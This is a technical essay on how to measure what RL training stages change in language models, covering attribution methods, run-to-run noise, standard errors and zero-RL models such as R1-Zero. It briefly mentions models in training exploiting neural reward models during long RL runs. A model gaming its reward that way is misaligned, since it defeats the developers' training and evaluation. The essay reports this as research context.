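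The two kinds of reward can also work against each other. DeepSeek found that as training on the helpfulness reward continued, the reward kept rising but results on Codeforces, a programming competition site, got worse. R1's Codeforces rating still rose from 1746 to 2029 over the whole stage, but that rise could combine a larger gain from RLVR with a loss from the preference reward. The mixture matters even more for refusals and similar behaviour. The stage included a reward model trained to tell safe responses from unsafe ones, so a change in refusals between Dev3 and R1 would be poor evidence about RLVR.

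### Estimating a removal effect without retraining

Measuring a removal effect directly means training the later stages again. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, proposed a way to estimate it from the records of a single run. They call the problem accountability attribution and define a stage S as a set of update steps. The counterfactual model is the one that would result if training skipped those steps and carried out all the others. The effect on a test example x is:

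τ = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ₀)

θ stands for the final weights, θ₀ for the final weights when training omits stage S, and γ for any measure of behaviour. The experiments use the log-probability of a label as γ.

The estimate begins with the change that one update made to the weights. Later updates alter this difference, because the gradient would have been slightly different at slightly different weights. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights a small distance down the gradient at each step, a difference d becomes approximately:

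d after the next step = (I − ηH) d

Here I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. For a single weight with a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each later step keeps 80% of the difference, so about 11% remains after ten steps. With a curvature of −2, the difference grows by 20% a step and reaches about 6.2 times its original size after ten steps.

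The full method also tracks momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights. For each update in the stage, it multiplies the difference that remains at the end of training by the gradient of γ, then sums the results. These differences do not depend on the test example, so researchers can compute them once and reuse them.

This first-order approximation treats the effect of a small change as linear. Zhang and colleagues proved that the error is at most proportional to the square of the size of the stage's updates, multiplied by a factor that can grow exponentially with the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. The method is therefore most reliable for small, late stages, where it is least needed, because if RL comes last, the checkpoint saved before RL began is already the model without RL.

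To check the estimates, the researchers trained models in three stages, then removed one stage at a time and retrained the later stages from the checkpoint before the removed stage. They then correlated the estimated and actual effects across test examples. For a Gemma-3 language model trained to detect toxic comments, the correlations were 0.86, 0.98 and 0.97 for the three stages. They were 0.93, 0.98 and 0.74 on chest X-rays, and 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84 on photographs of faces. On handwritten digits, the average correlation was 0.95.

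Another experiment on the toxicity task was closer to an audit. Comments that mention race, gender or religion are more often labelled toxic, and a model can learn to rely on such mentions. The researchers divided training into ten stages and estimated how much each stage had helped the model predict whether a comment mentioned a demographic group. Skipping the three stages with the highest estimates made the model worse at predicting this, and skipping the two with negative estimates made it better. The same procedure could in principle find the stage that caused an unwanted disposition.

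These results are encouraging for classifiers, but a high correlation means only that the method ranks examples well, and it could still get the size of a stage's effect wrong. None of the tests involved RL. The formula assumes SGD with momentum, whereas developers commonly train language models with Adam, which scales the update to each weight separately. The largest language model in the tests of computing cost had 410 million parameters, of which training updated fewer than a million. R1 has 671 billion, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the method can work for large models.

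### When the data depend on the model

The estimator also assumes that each later step would have used the same batch of data. This is reasonable for SFT on a fixed dataset, but in RL the model generates its own training data, so changing its earlier training would also change the later batches. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) describes this as a circular dependency that existing attribution methods cannot handle.

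*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two counterfactuals that are identical for fixed data. Both change one training event. Replay then trains the altered learner on the data that the original learner collected, while recollection lets the altered learner collect new data. If DeepSeek had skipped R1's first RL stage but kept the 800,000 samples, R1 would have been the same, because the second SFT stage restarted from V3-Base. The first RL stage therefore has zero effect under replay. Under recollection, DeepSeek would have had to draw the reasoning samples from a checkpoint such as Dev1, which scored 15 points lower on AIME. The loss in R1's performance could be substantial, though keeping only correct answers would make up for some of it. DeepSeek does not report such a run.

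Rege proved that replay can even give an effect the wrong sign. The proof uses a two-armed bandit, where a learner repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown rewards. An early experience can look harmful when the later data are fixed, yet help overall because it leads the learner to a better choice in the next round. The gap between these two effects shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided that the probability of choosing either option never gets close to 1. RL on language models uses small learning rates (0.000003 for R1-Zero), but the gap may still be large because training runs for thousands of steps and models give many tokens a probability close to 1.

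Recollection can sometimes be calculated from recorded data. Rege showed that this works if the learner affects future data only through its own choices and the probabilities of those choices are known. One can then reweight the recorded data by how likely the altered learner would have been to produce it. RLVR nearly meets the first condition, since neither the questions nor the checker normally depends on the model. The calculation would be difficult in practice because the weight is a product of probability ratios over every token in the run, so for a whole stage a few samples would probably dominate the result.

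In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) extended the first-order approach to RL itself. Their estimate has one term for how a training sample changes later updates and another for how it changes the data the model later collects. They tested it on two simulated robots over two rounds of training by removing groups of samples and retraining with freshly collected data. Including the data-collection term barely changed the estimate's rank correlation with the retraining results, which went from 0.191 to 0.192 on one robot and stayed at 0.218 on the other.

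That could mean replay is good enough, at least over two rounds. But correlations of about 0.2 are too low to tell us much about whether the missing term matters. Liu and colleagues also caution that the term may not be small in other settings. Their experiments did not try removing an entire RL stage, which is a far larger change than removing a few samples.

For now, repeating the training is the more dependable method, and it may be cheaper than it sounds. *DeepSeek-R1* estimates that training R1 cost $82,000, assuming $2 per GPU-hour, and that creating the SFT data cost another $10,000. For roughly that total, DeepSeek could generate new samples from Dev1, repeat the later stages and directly measure what R1's first RL stage contributed.

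## How large a difference must be to exceed run-to-run noise

Every score in the two-by-two calculation from *DeepSeek-R1* came from a single training run. If DeepSeek had repeated a run with the same recipe, the score would have been slightly different, and so would any stage contrast calculated from it. The noise floor is the spread of a measurement across repeated runs of one recipe. Without an estimate of it, we can't tell whether the 1.7-point gain on the 2024 AIME during R1's last RL stage came from RL or from run-to-run variation.

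### Sources of variation

The sampled answers, the choice of test questions, the automated judge, the SFT run and the RL run all contribute to the spread.

Reasoning models normally sample each token from their predicted probabilities, so one checkpoint can answer the same question differently each time. The questions are also a sample, so another 30 competition problems of the same difficulty would raise some checkpoints' scores and lower others', even if every answer were deterministic.

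If a language model grades the answers, its verdicts can also vary. Researchers can measure this variation by grading the same answers repeatedly. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) did this with five independent ratings of each of 1,086 responses and five judgments of each of 1,037 pairs. But repetition reveals only a judge's random errors. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek and at first found that one of them had become less grammatical. A bug had put a stray marker in front of correct answers, and the judge failed them for it, so rerunning the judge on the faulty text would have confirmed the wrong result. After the fix, the loss became a gain, from 32 of 57 items correct to 40 of 58.

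Training adds its own variation through the seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator. In SFT, the seed usually sets the order of the examples and the initial values of any newly added weights. In RL, it also affects which answers the model samples, and because the model trains on those answers, small early differences can grow. Even the same seed doesn't guarantee the same result, since parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order. *LODESTAR* (2026), which used RL to train a prompting component for question answering, reports that repeating a run with the same seed changed the average score by 0.10 points, whereas three runs that differed only in the grouping and order of their training questions had a standard deviation of 0.54.

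Papers often call all of these "seed variance" and print one error bar. What the bar covers depends on what the researchers repeated:

| Error bar | Sampled answers | Choice of questions | SFT seed | RL seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over repeated evaluations of one checkpoint | Yes | No | No | No |
| Interval from resampling the questions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Spread over RL runs from one SFT checkpoint | Yes | No | No | Yes |
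| Spread over runs of the whole pipeline | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Random judging errors add to the variation in every row if the judge is rerun each time, but consistent errors don't add to any. The second row is easy to misread. Intervals from resampling tasks already include sampling variation, even with one answer per task, because each answer is itself a random sample. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) warns that its intervals, which come from resampling 200 tasks with one answer each, miss seed variance, and it adds five repeat evaluations to check. Neither the intervals nor the repeats capture variation between training runs.

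### The standard error of a stage contrast

Suppose two checkpoints, one from before RL and one from after, answer the same N questions K times each. Let aᵢ be the probability that the earlier checkpoint answers question i correctly, and bᵢ the same for the later one. The estimated effect is the average of bᵢ − aᵢ. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of such an estimate into a part from the questions and a part from the answers. For this comparison, the standard error (SE) is given by:

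SE² = (1/N) × [ variance of (bᵢ − aᵢ) across questions + (1/K) × average of aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) + bᵢ(1 − bᵢ) ]

The first term reflects how much RL's effect varies across questions. The second comes from the Bernoulli variance of the sampled answers, and it shrinks as K grows.

When a checkpoint answers each of N questions once, the variance of its score is p(1 − p)/N, where p is its accuracy. This includes noise from both the choice of questions and the sampling of answers. On a 30-question test at 50% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. If an analyst treats two such scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large, or 12.9 points, so the difference must exceed about 25 points to be significant at the 5% level.

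Pairing the answers by question reduces the standard error of the difference, because a question that is hard for one checkpoint tends to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that with one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is usually about as large as that of a single score. On the 30-question test that is 9.1 points, so the threshold falls to about 18 points.

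An invented example shows what additional answers contribute. Before RL, a checkpoint solves ten easy questions 90% of the time, ten medium ones 50% of the time and ten hard ones 10% of the time. RL raises the medium questions to 80% and changes nothing else, so the average rises from 50% to 60%. The standard errors of that 10-point gain are:

| Answers per question | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
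| 1 | 12.8 | 9.6 |
| 16 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| 64 | 8.9 | 2.8 |
| Unlimited | 8.8 | 2.6 |

With one answer per question, the gain is about the size of its standard error. With 16 answers per question and the checkpoints paired by question, the gain is nearly three times its standard error. More answers help little, because the remaining 2.6 points of standard error come from having only 30 questions. Without pairing, the standard error would be 8.8 points even with unlimited answers.

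Most researchers want to measure a model's general ability, so their standard error should include the variation between questions as well as the noise in the answers. For the checkpoint before RL, with 16 answers to each of 30 questions, that standard error is 6.2 points. For someone who cares only about these 30 questions, only answer noise matters, and the standard error is 1.7 points. A common mistake is to count the answers as 480 independent results, which gives 2.3 points, too low for general ability and too high for these 30 questions alone.

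Pairing the comparison and averaging over many answers can make much smaller differences detectable. For HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang calculates that these methods reduce the smallest significant difference at 50% accuracy from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

### Re-evaluating published gains

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine models 20 times each on the 2024 AIME, the 40-question 2023 AMC and MATH500. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest variation on the two small tests. The 15 is puzzling because if a model gives one independent answer to each of the 30 fixed AIME questions, the true standard deviation cannot exceed 9.1 points, and the largest in the paper's table of AIME results is 8.9. The 15 may be the gap between the best and worst runs.

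These repeats show only part of the noise. In the paper's table, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scores 28.7 on the 2024 AIME, with a standard deviation of 4.8 across ten evaluations. The formula above gives a total standard error of 8.3 for one evaluation at that accuracy. Variation between repeats therefore accounts for about a third of the total variance, and the choice of questions accounts for the rest.

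Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-evaluated released models that other groups had trained by RL from this distilled model. Each score is a mean over ten evaluations, and the ± figure is the standard deviation between them:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (start) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
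| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but the re-evaluation found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR did improve, by 8.3 points on the 2024 test, with a standard error of 2.6 from answer sampling, and by 8.0 points on the 2025 test. The 2025 test matters because it adds 30 new questions, which repeating the 2024 test cannot do.

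The paper concludes that RL-trained models overfit, partly because gains such as FastCuRL's were smaller on the 2025 test. The evidence from FastCuRL is weak because its gain fell by 2.9 points, from 7.6 to 4.7, which is no larger than the standard error from answer sampling alone. RL from base models fared better under re-evaluation. Oat-Zero, which started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, raised the MATH500 score from 64.3 to 79.4, far more than sampling error on 500 questions could explain.

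Averaging does not remove systematic differences between evaluations. The same Open-RS model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points between computing clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. On a tool-use benchmark, *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found deviations of up to about 3% across ten evaluation seeds in multi-turn conversations. Adding a few instructions to the system prompt improved one model at least as much as RL training typically does. A comparison of checkpoints from different training stages therefore needs the same hardware, software and prompt for both.

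Each of these re-evaluations also tests a single finished checkpoint. DeepScaleR's released weights do better than their starting point on these tests, but repeated evaluation can't show whether its recipe would reliably produce such a gain. That would require repeated training runs.

### Variation between training runs

After weeks of interpreting differences between training datasets, Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran the same SFT configuration three times with different seeds. On a fixed set of 1,000 questions, with no random sampling of answers, the runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe that they had measured from single runs.

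They describe training variance as roughly twice the sampling error, apparently by comparing that range with the ±3.4 points expected from drawing 1,000 questions. The gap is wider when both are expressed as standard deviations. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, the standard error from sampling questions is about 1.7 points, while the standard deviation between training runs is 4.4. The 4.4 is very uncertain, though, because three runs are compatible with a true value anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7.

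The number of runs needed for each recipe follows from the spread. To detect a difference Δ at the 5% level with 90% power, when runs have a standard deviation σ:

n ≈ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ]²

The run-to-run standard deviation was 4.4 points, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed about 11 runs per recipe to confirm their largest effect (6.3 points) and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points, both more than their budget allowed.

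Each measure needs its own noise floor, because a behaviour can vary less between runs than accuracy does. Much of the bad run's drop in accuracy came from logic questions, and it failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two runs. But the typical length of the reasoning varied little, at 132, 148 and 152 words. All three runs also reasoned almost entirely in Greek, although that measure was near its maximum and so had little room to vary.

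RL runs have often been more consistent than these SFT runs. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs, starting all runs of each model size from the same SFT checkpoint. They ran three versions of the reward with three seeds each. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was 0.7 to 1.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and at most about 0.5 points for the 32-billion-parameter model.

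The kinds of failure varied more between seeds than accuracy did, but the reward also had a much larger effect on them. A loose reward counted only tests with short inputs, while a strict one counted all tests. The resulting 32-billion-parameter models had almost the same accuracy, 61.7% and 61.6%, so comparing accuracy alone would have shown no effect. On hard problems, however, the loosely rewarded model ran out of time or memory in 17.3 ± 1.3% of attempts, and the strictly rewarded one in 8.7 ± 0.9%, a difference of about nine times its standard error. The share of wrong answers and crashes was higher with the strict reward, at 49.0 ± 3.3% compared with 37.5 ± 0.7% with the loose one.

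RL and SFT showed similar run-to-run noise in *SD-Search* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which trained three 3-billion-parameter search agents (models that query a document collection while they reason) with five seeds each. Two agents used RL and one used SFT on reasoning derived from a 72-billion-parameter teacher. The standard deviation of the average score over seven tests was 0.8 points for each RL agent and 0.7 for the SFT agent. The paper describes the SFT agent as slightly more stable, but five seeds are too few to distinguish 0.7 from 0.8. The size of the test mattered far more, with standard deviations between 2.2 and 2.8 points on the smallest test, which had 125 questions.

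The spread also depends on the reward, so a noise floor measured on a stable recipe would not be a reliable guide for judging an unstable one. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) deliberately gave Qwen3-8B wrong rewards at various rates during RL on short programming problems, in 37 runs with three to six seeds per rate. The score, averaged over two late checkpoints, had a standard deviation of 1.4 points with correct rewards, 3.1 when 40% of the groups of answers had their rewards reversed, and 33.9 at 50%.

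Their seed records also show how an interval can understate uncertainty. With 20% of the rewards reversed, the estimated loss is 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.9 to a gain of 1.8. That interval covers variation between training runs tested on the same 90 problems, but not variation from the choice of problems. If each problem were scored simply as right or wrong, drawing 90 new ones would give a single score a standard error of about 3 points.

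| Study | What the seeds changed | Runs per recipe | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | SFT, 36 billion parameters | 3 | 4.4 |
| Zheng and colleagues | RL, 7 billion | 3 | 0.7–1.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues | RL, 32 billion | 3 | About 0.5 or less |
| Ma and colleagues | RL, 3 billion | 5 | 0.8 |
| Ma and colleagues | SFT, 3 billion | 5 | 0.7 |
| Plesner and colleagues | RL with correct rewards, 8 billion | 4 | 1.4 |

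The table can't rank RL against SFT because the tests and models differ too much. It does suggest that a one-point change after a single RL run is usually weak evidence. Averaging three runs still leaves a wide confidence interval, partly because three runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the sample standard deviation is 1.0 point, the 95% interval for the mean is about ±2.5 points. With five runs and a standard deviation of 0.8 points, it is about ±1.0 point.

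### What a frozen starting checkpoint removes

All the RL runs in the table started from a fixed checkpoint, which is one reason for their consistency. A simple model shows what fixing it does. Suppose an SFT run finishes a points above or below the average for its recipe. After RL, a fraction b of that advantage remains, and RL adds its own random error e:

- score after SFT = SFT average + a
- score after RL = RL average + b × a + e

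The variance of the final score across runs of the whole pipeline is b² × var(a) + var(e). If every RL run starts from the same SFT checkpoint, a is constant and only var(e) remains. Runs of the whole pipeline therefore vary at least as much as runs of the last stage alone, as long as var(e) is the same for every SFT checkpoint.

Because a affects both checkpoints in the stage contrast, the contrast's variance across whole pipelines is (1 − b)² × var(a) + var(e). Suppose the standard deviations are 4.4 points for SFT and 1.0 for RL, similar to those in the table. If RL preserves the whole SFT advantage (b = 1), the final scores have a standard deviation of 4.5 points and the contrast has one of 1.0. If RL erases that advantage (b = 0), the final scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 and the contrast has one of 4.5, so RL's measured effect depends heavily on how good the SFT run happened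 to be.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that RL on one of their SFT checkpoints cut the share of answers that missed the requested format from 24% to 2.5%. Across three SFT seeds of a related configuration, that share had ranged from 3% to 41%. If they had compared an SFT checkpoint from one run with the RL-trained descendant of another, the drop could easily have come from variation between seeds. They measured the same checkpoint before and after RL, which rules that out, and the share stayed flat in a control run with random rewards. The size of the drop still depends on the starting checkpoint, because an RL run that started at 3% could not have improved by 21 points.

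Few papers directly measure run-to-run spread in both the earlier and final stages of one pipeline. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports trivia accuracy for four runs of its first two training stages (standard deviation 1.6 points) and for three runs of its final stage from the same starting checkpoint (standard deviation 1.0 points). The final-stage spread is smaller, as expected, but with so few runs the difference is not statistically significant.

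Repeating a whole pipeline can produce much wider variation when the pipeline involves choices. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), each AI agent post-trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model three times. Most standard deviations in the final models' scores were between 1 and 3 points, but one agent's was 5.6 in mathematics and another's was 6.9 in coding. An agent can make different decisions each time, so these figures reflect those decisions as well as randomness in training. Human teams can also make different decisions each time, but they rarely repeat a project to measure the effect.

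### A noise floor for weights and activations

Researchers also compare checkpoints by measuring how far the weights have moved or how much the activations on a fixed set of prompts have changed. These measurements vary between training runs, even though repeating them on the same checkpoint gives almost exactly the same numbers. RL will always move the weights, so researchers need to know how much of the movement would happen again if they repeated the training.

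To find out, a researcher can train twins, two models from the same start by the same recipe with different seeds. Let u and v be their changes from the starting checkpoint, written as lists of numbers. Suppose each consists of a shared part m, which the recipe reliably produces, and a private part that depends on the seed. If the private parts are equally large and unrelated to each other or to m, then:

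- squared distance of each twin from the start = |m|² + |private part|²
- squared distance between the twins = 2 × |private part|²

When two runs of the same training start from the same checkpoint, the squared size of the reproducible change, |m|², can be estimated by taking the squared distance from the checkpoint to a run and subtracting half the squared distance between the runs. If the changes specific to each run are larger than the reproducible change, the runs end up further from each other than from the checkpoint.

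In *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), three RL runs made very different changes to an input image but produced about the same behaviour. The runs started from the same image and left the model's weights alone. Their final images were 33 to 41 levels from the starting image (a root-mean-square difference between pixels) but 40 to 58 levels from one another. At the midpoints of those ranges, the formula gives a reproducible change of about 13 levels out of 37, or 12% of the squared distance. All three images led to scores within three points of each other on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics.

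The same check applies to a language model's weights, though they are much more complex than an image. Zheng and colleagues found that the weight difference between their loosely and strictly rewarded models was spread almost evenly over the 64 layers and over many directions within each layer. When they exchanged layers between the two models, however, the middle half accounted for the whole change in behaviour. Much of the weight difference in the other layers could be seed noise, and comparing models trained with the same reward but different seeds would show how much.

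When a researcher compares RL with another stage, the twins should go through the whole procedure, including the fitting of any probe or direction to the activations. If RL shifts a refusal direction by 5 degrees and twin RL runs differ from each other by 4, most of the shift may be peculiar to one run. Very small changes, like those of the RL-trained models in the preliminary XSTest run described earlier, call for the same caution, because only a comparison of twins could show whether they have a consistent direction.

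### When a release contains one run

Developers usually publish one checkpoint per stage, even when they release every stage openly, so an outsider has to approximate the noise from training. They can still calculate the noise from questions and answers as before.

If the release includes checkpoints saved during RL, the spread among neighbouring checkpoints is the nearest substitute for repeated RL runs. Wang compared two training runs from a common start on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. With one answer per problem, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each run over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. The averaging removes much of the noise from sampling answers and small fluctuations between training steps. Neighbouring checkpoints share almost all of their training history, so they don't show how much results vary with the RL seed.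 Over a longer window, such as the extension of Olmo 3's RL run, the spread also includes progress from training.

Developers may also have released the best of several checkpoints, which makes a gain look larger than it would in a typical run. In Plesner and colleagues' runs with correct rewards, the best score averaged 90.0% and the score at a fixed late step averaged 88.4%. Choosing the best of several runs has the same effect and is rarely detectable from a single release. *LODESTAR* addresses this problem by reporting that its main run was the median of three.

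A second option is to repeat the recipe on a model small enough to train several times, varying the RL seed, and the SFT seed too if the replication covers both stages. However, the spread may differ between model sizes. In the coding experiments it was larger at 7 billion parameters than at 32 billion, so a small replica might overstate the noise, but there is no general rule for correcting this. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) retrained a 42-million-parameter model from scratch with several seeds and found that the standard deviation on one test was 29% of the mean with one early training corpus and under 2% with two others. A replica that changes the data as well as the model size could therefore misestimate the spread by a factor of ten.

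Repeating only the RL stage from the released SFT checkpoint gives the most relevant estimate of run-to-run noise and also tests the causal effect of that stage. It requires the RL questions, the reward code and considerable computing power. One of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning runs by Zheng and colleagues occupied 256 GPUs for about 44 hours. If an outsider's setup differs from the developer's, the gap between the new runs and the released model will reflect both that difference and noise, so the new runs should first be compared with each other. Because these runs all start from one SFT checkpoint, their spread can support a claim that RL improved this model by a certain amount, but not a claim about what RL would have done after another run of the same SFT.

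## Models trained by reinforcement learning alone, and what their base models already contain

In zero-RL, developers apply RL directly to a base model, without SFT first. RL is the only stage between the base and the finished model, so it accounts for the whole difference between them. The model generates every answer used in its updates, and no teacher writes the training text or scores the tokens.

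This makes zero-RL models the simplest ones for studying the effects of RL. But the result depends on the base model, because pretraining and mid-training can include the same kinds of text as an SFT dataset. If a base model can already solve a problem in a way that ordinary prompts rarely elicit, RL may need to change the model only slightly.

### R1-Zero's training run

The best-known zero-RL model is DeepSeek's R1-Zero. A base model has no chat format, so DeepSeek placed each question in a short template. The template, reproduced in the paper *DeepSeek-R1*, describes an assistant who first thinks about the problem and then answers, with the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. It gives no advice on how to reason, because DeepSeek wanted to see what the model would do without it.

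Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 sampled answers to each, and the only rewards were for accuracy and format. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning because it had seen the models being trained exploit them in long runs. R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million of its own answers over 10,400 steps. The paper reports this as 1.6 passes through the questions, which implies a set of about 208,000. But its list of RL data has only about 80,000 reasoning questions, so it is unclear exactly which questions R1-Zero trained on.

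DeepSeek replaced the reference model in GRPO's drift penalty with the current model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed R1-Zero's drift from V3-Base but did not limit how far it could eventually drift.

Accuracy rose on the 2024 AIME, and on the hardest of the MATH dataset's five difficulty levels it went from about 55% to 90%. Answers grew steadily longer, eventually reaching thousands of tokens. DeepSeek also counted words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after step 8,000.

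The word counts are weak evidence that R1-Zero learned a new kind of reasoning. Longer answers contain more of most words, and the jump in uses of "wait" came at about the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit.

The update rule can also cause some of the lengthening in zero-RL. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies a bias in GRPO that can make wrong answers progressively longer. GRPO's original formula divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so a long wrong answer gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, each token gets a weight of −0.00058 in a 1,000-token answer but −0.000145 in a 4,000-token one. Dr. GRPO removes this division too. The objective in *DeepSeek-R1* omits the division, so the bias may not have affected R1-Zero.

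R1-Zero also sometimes mixed Chinese and English within one piece of reasoning. DeepSeek suggests this may be because V3-Base's training text was mostly in those two languages, and no reward favoured keeping to one. The zero-RL run did produce the mixing, but it could not have done so from a base model that knew only English.

### Open versions of the recipe

Other groups soon repeated the recipe on smaller models. Many of these projects, including Open-Reasoner-Zero, started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra pretraining on mathematics, in only 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs. The resulting model, Oat-Zero, gained 15 points on MATH500, and the gain held up in the re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Researchers can repeat a run this short with several seeds.

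Relying on one model family is a weakness, because any peculiarity of Qwen2.5 will affect every study that uses it. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied zero-RL to open base models from several families. It also measured reasoning behaviour more directly than word counts do, by using GPT-4o to identify backtracking, verification, subgoal setting and enumeration of cases in the models' answers. An answer counts as backtracking only if it identifies an error and explicitly changes method, so the word "wait" isn't enough. The base model's answers must be checked in the same way, since RL cannot have created a behaviour that was already there.

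The Allen Institute trained all the models in its Olmo 3 RL-Zero family from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base but varied the reward. It trained separate models on mathematics, code, precise instruction-following and general tasks, plus one on a mixture. If all of these models develop a behaviour, it probably doesn't depend on one kind of reward. If only the mathematics model develops it, the mathematics questions or their reward are the likely cause, provided the difference exceeds run-to-run noise.

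The Olmo 3 family also addresses a problem with most open zero-RL research. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading studies started from models with undisclosed pretraining data, so nobody could check whether it contained the test questions. For RL-Zero, they removed overlap between the RL questions and Olmo 3's pretraining and mid-training data, so that the model could not earn rewards by reproducing solutions from its earlier training. However, the mid-training data, which is public, still included worked reasoning that the developers had added on purpose, so the base model had already been trained on the kind of text that SFT uses.

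### How clean the starting point is

DeepSeek trained V3-Base on web pages and e-books without deliberately adding synthetic text, but found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that the mathematics and code in the corpus exposed V3-Base to a large amount of reasoning text, and argues that this exposure let the model generate plausible solutions for RL to select from. By DeepSeek's account, then, R1-Zero's success depended partly on reasoning that V3-Base had already learned. Zero-RL excludes distillation only from post-training, so V3-Base may have learned some of that reasoning through indirect distillation during pretraining.

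Pretraining data can also contain test questions. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a sequence of ten tokens with a test question or its solution, including about six million texts in mathematics. This method misses paraphrases, and DeepSeek acknowledges that benchmarks released before 2024 may be contaminated. The same could be true of the 2024 AIME, which took place several months before V3-Base's data cutoff in July 2024. R1 later solved 75% of problems from the 2025 AIME, close to its 79.8% on the 2024 test, so memorised problems probably explain little of its 2024 score, though this is only indirect evidence about R1-Zero.

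To test whether zero-RL needs a base that has seen the output of reasoning models, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first of the current reasoning models. After about 10,000 updates, the resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 AIME. Alibaba's instruct version of the base scored 7.9% and 4.6%. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems did not exist when Alibaba trained the base.

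The experiment makes it unlikely that zero-RL works only by recovering reasoning copied from o1. But it doesn't measure the effect of RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, because DeepSeek used the instruct version for comparison, not the base model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* that Alibaba made the instruct models by SFT followed by GRPO. DeepSeek therefore compared two RL-trained models, only one of which had gone through SFT first.

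DeepSeek gives no AIME score for the base model. The base probably scored lower than the instruct version, since on MATH it scored 50.4 with four worked examples in the prompt, while the instruct version scored 75.1 with none. If so, zero-RL raised the AIME score by more than the 14.4 points between the zero-RL model and the instruct version.

Qwen2-Math-7B's pretraining corpus of about 700 billion tokens also included question-and-answer pairs that Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a chat model, had refined or written. Alibaba expanded the corpus to more than a trillion tokens for the next generation, Qwen2.5-Math, partly with text from Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, which had been trained with reinforcement learning (GRPO). Any zero-RL run that starts from Qwen2.5-Math therefore starts from a model that has already trained on the output of an RL-trained model.

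The quality of the base model also determines whether zero-RL works. DeepSeek first tried zero-RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. The models' answers became longer but repetitive, and their AIME scores did not improve. DeepSeek concluded that zero-RL needs a large enough base. But Qwen2-Math-7B, which also has 7 billion parameters, did improve, so the amount of mathematics in pretraining probably matters as well as size.

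### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that RL improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B even with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the later debate, reports that random rewards raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and even Qwen's gains mostly vanished on the 2025 AIME.

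The result is surprising because when rewards are assigned by coin flip, every answer's advantage in GRPO averages out to zero, so the updates have no consistent direction. Researchers have proposed three main explanations.

Shao and colleagues suggested that, because of clipping, random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. If clipping stops rewarding an increase once a token's probability has risen by 20%, a token with a probability of 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%. A token at 90% would reach it at 108%, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its rise. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, and it did so more often after training on random rewards.

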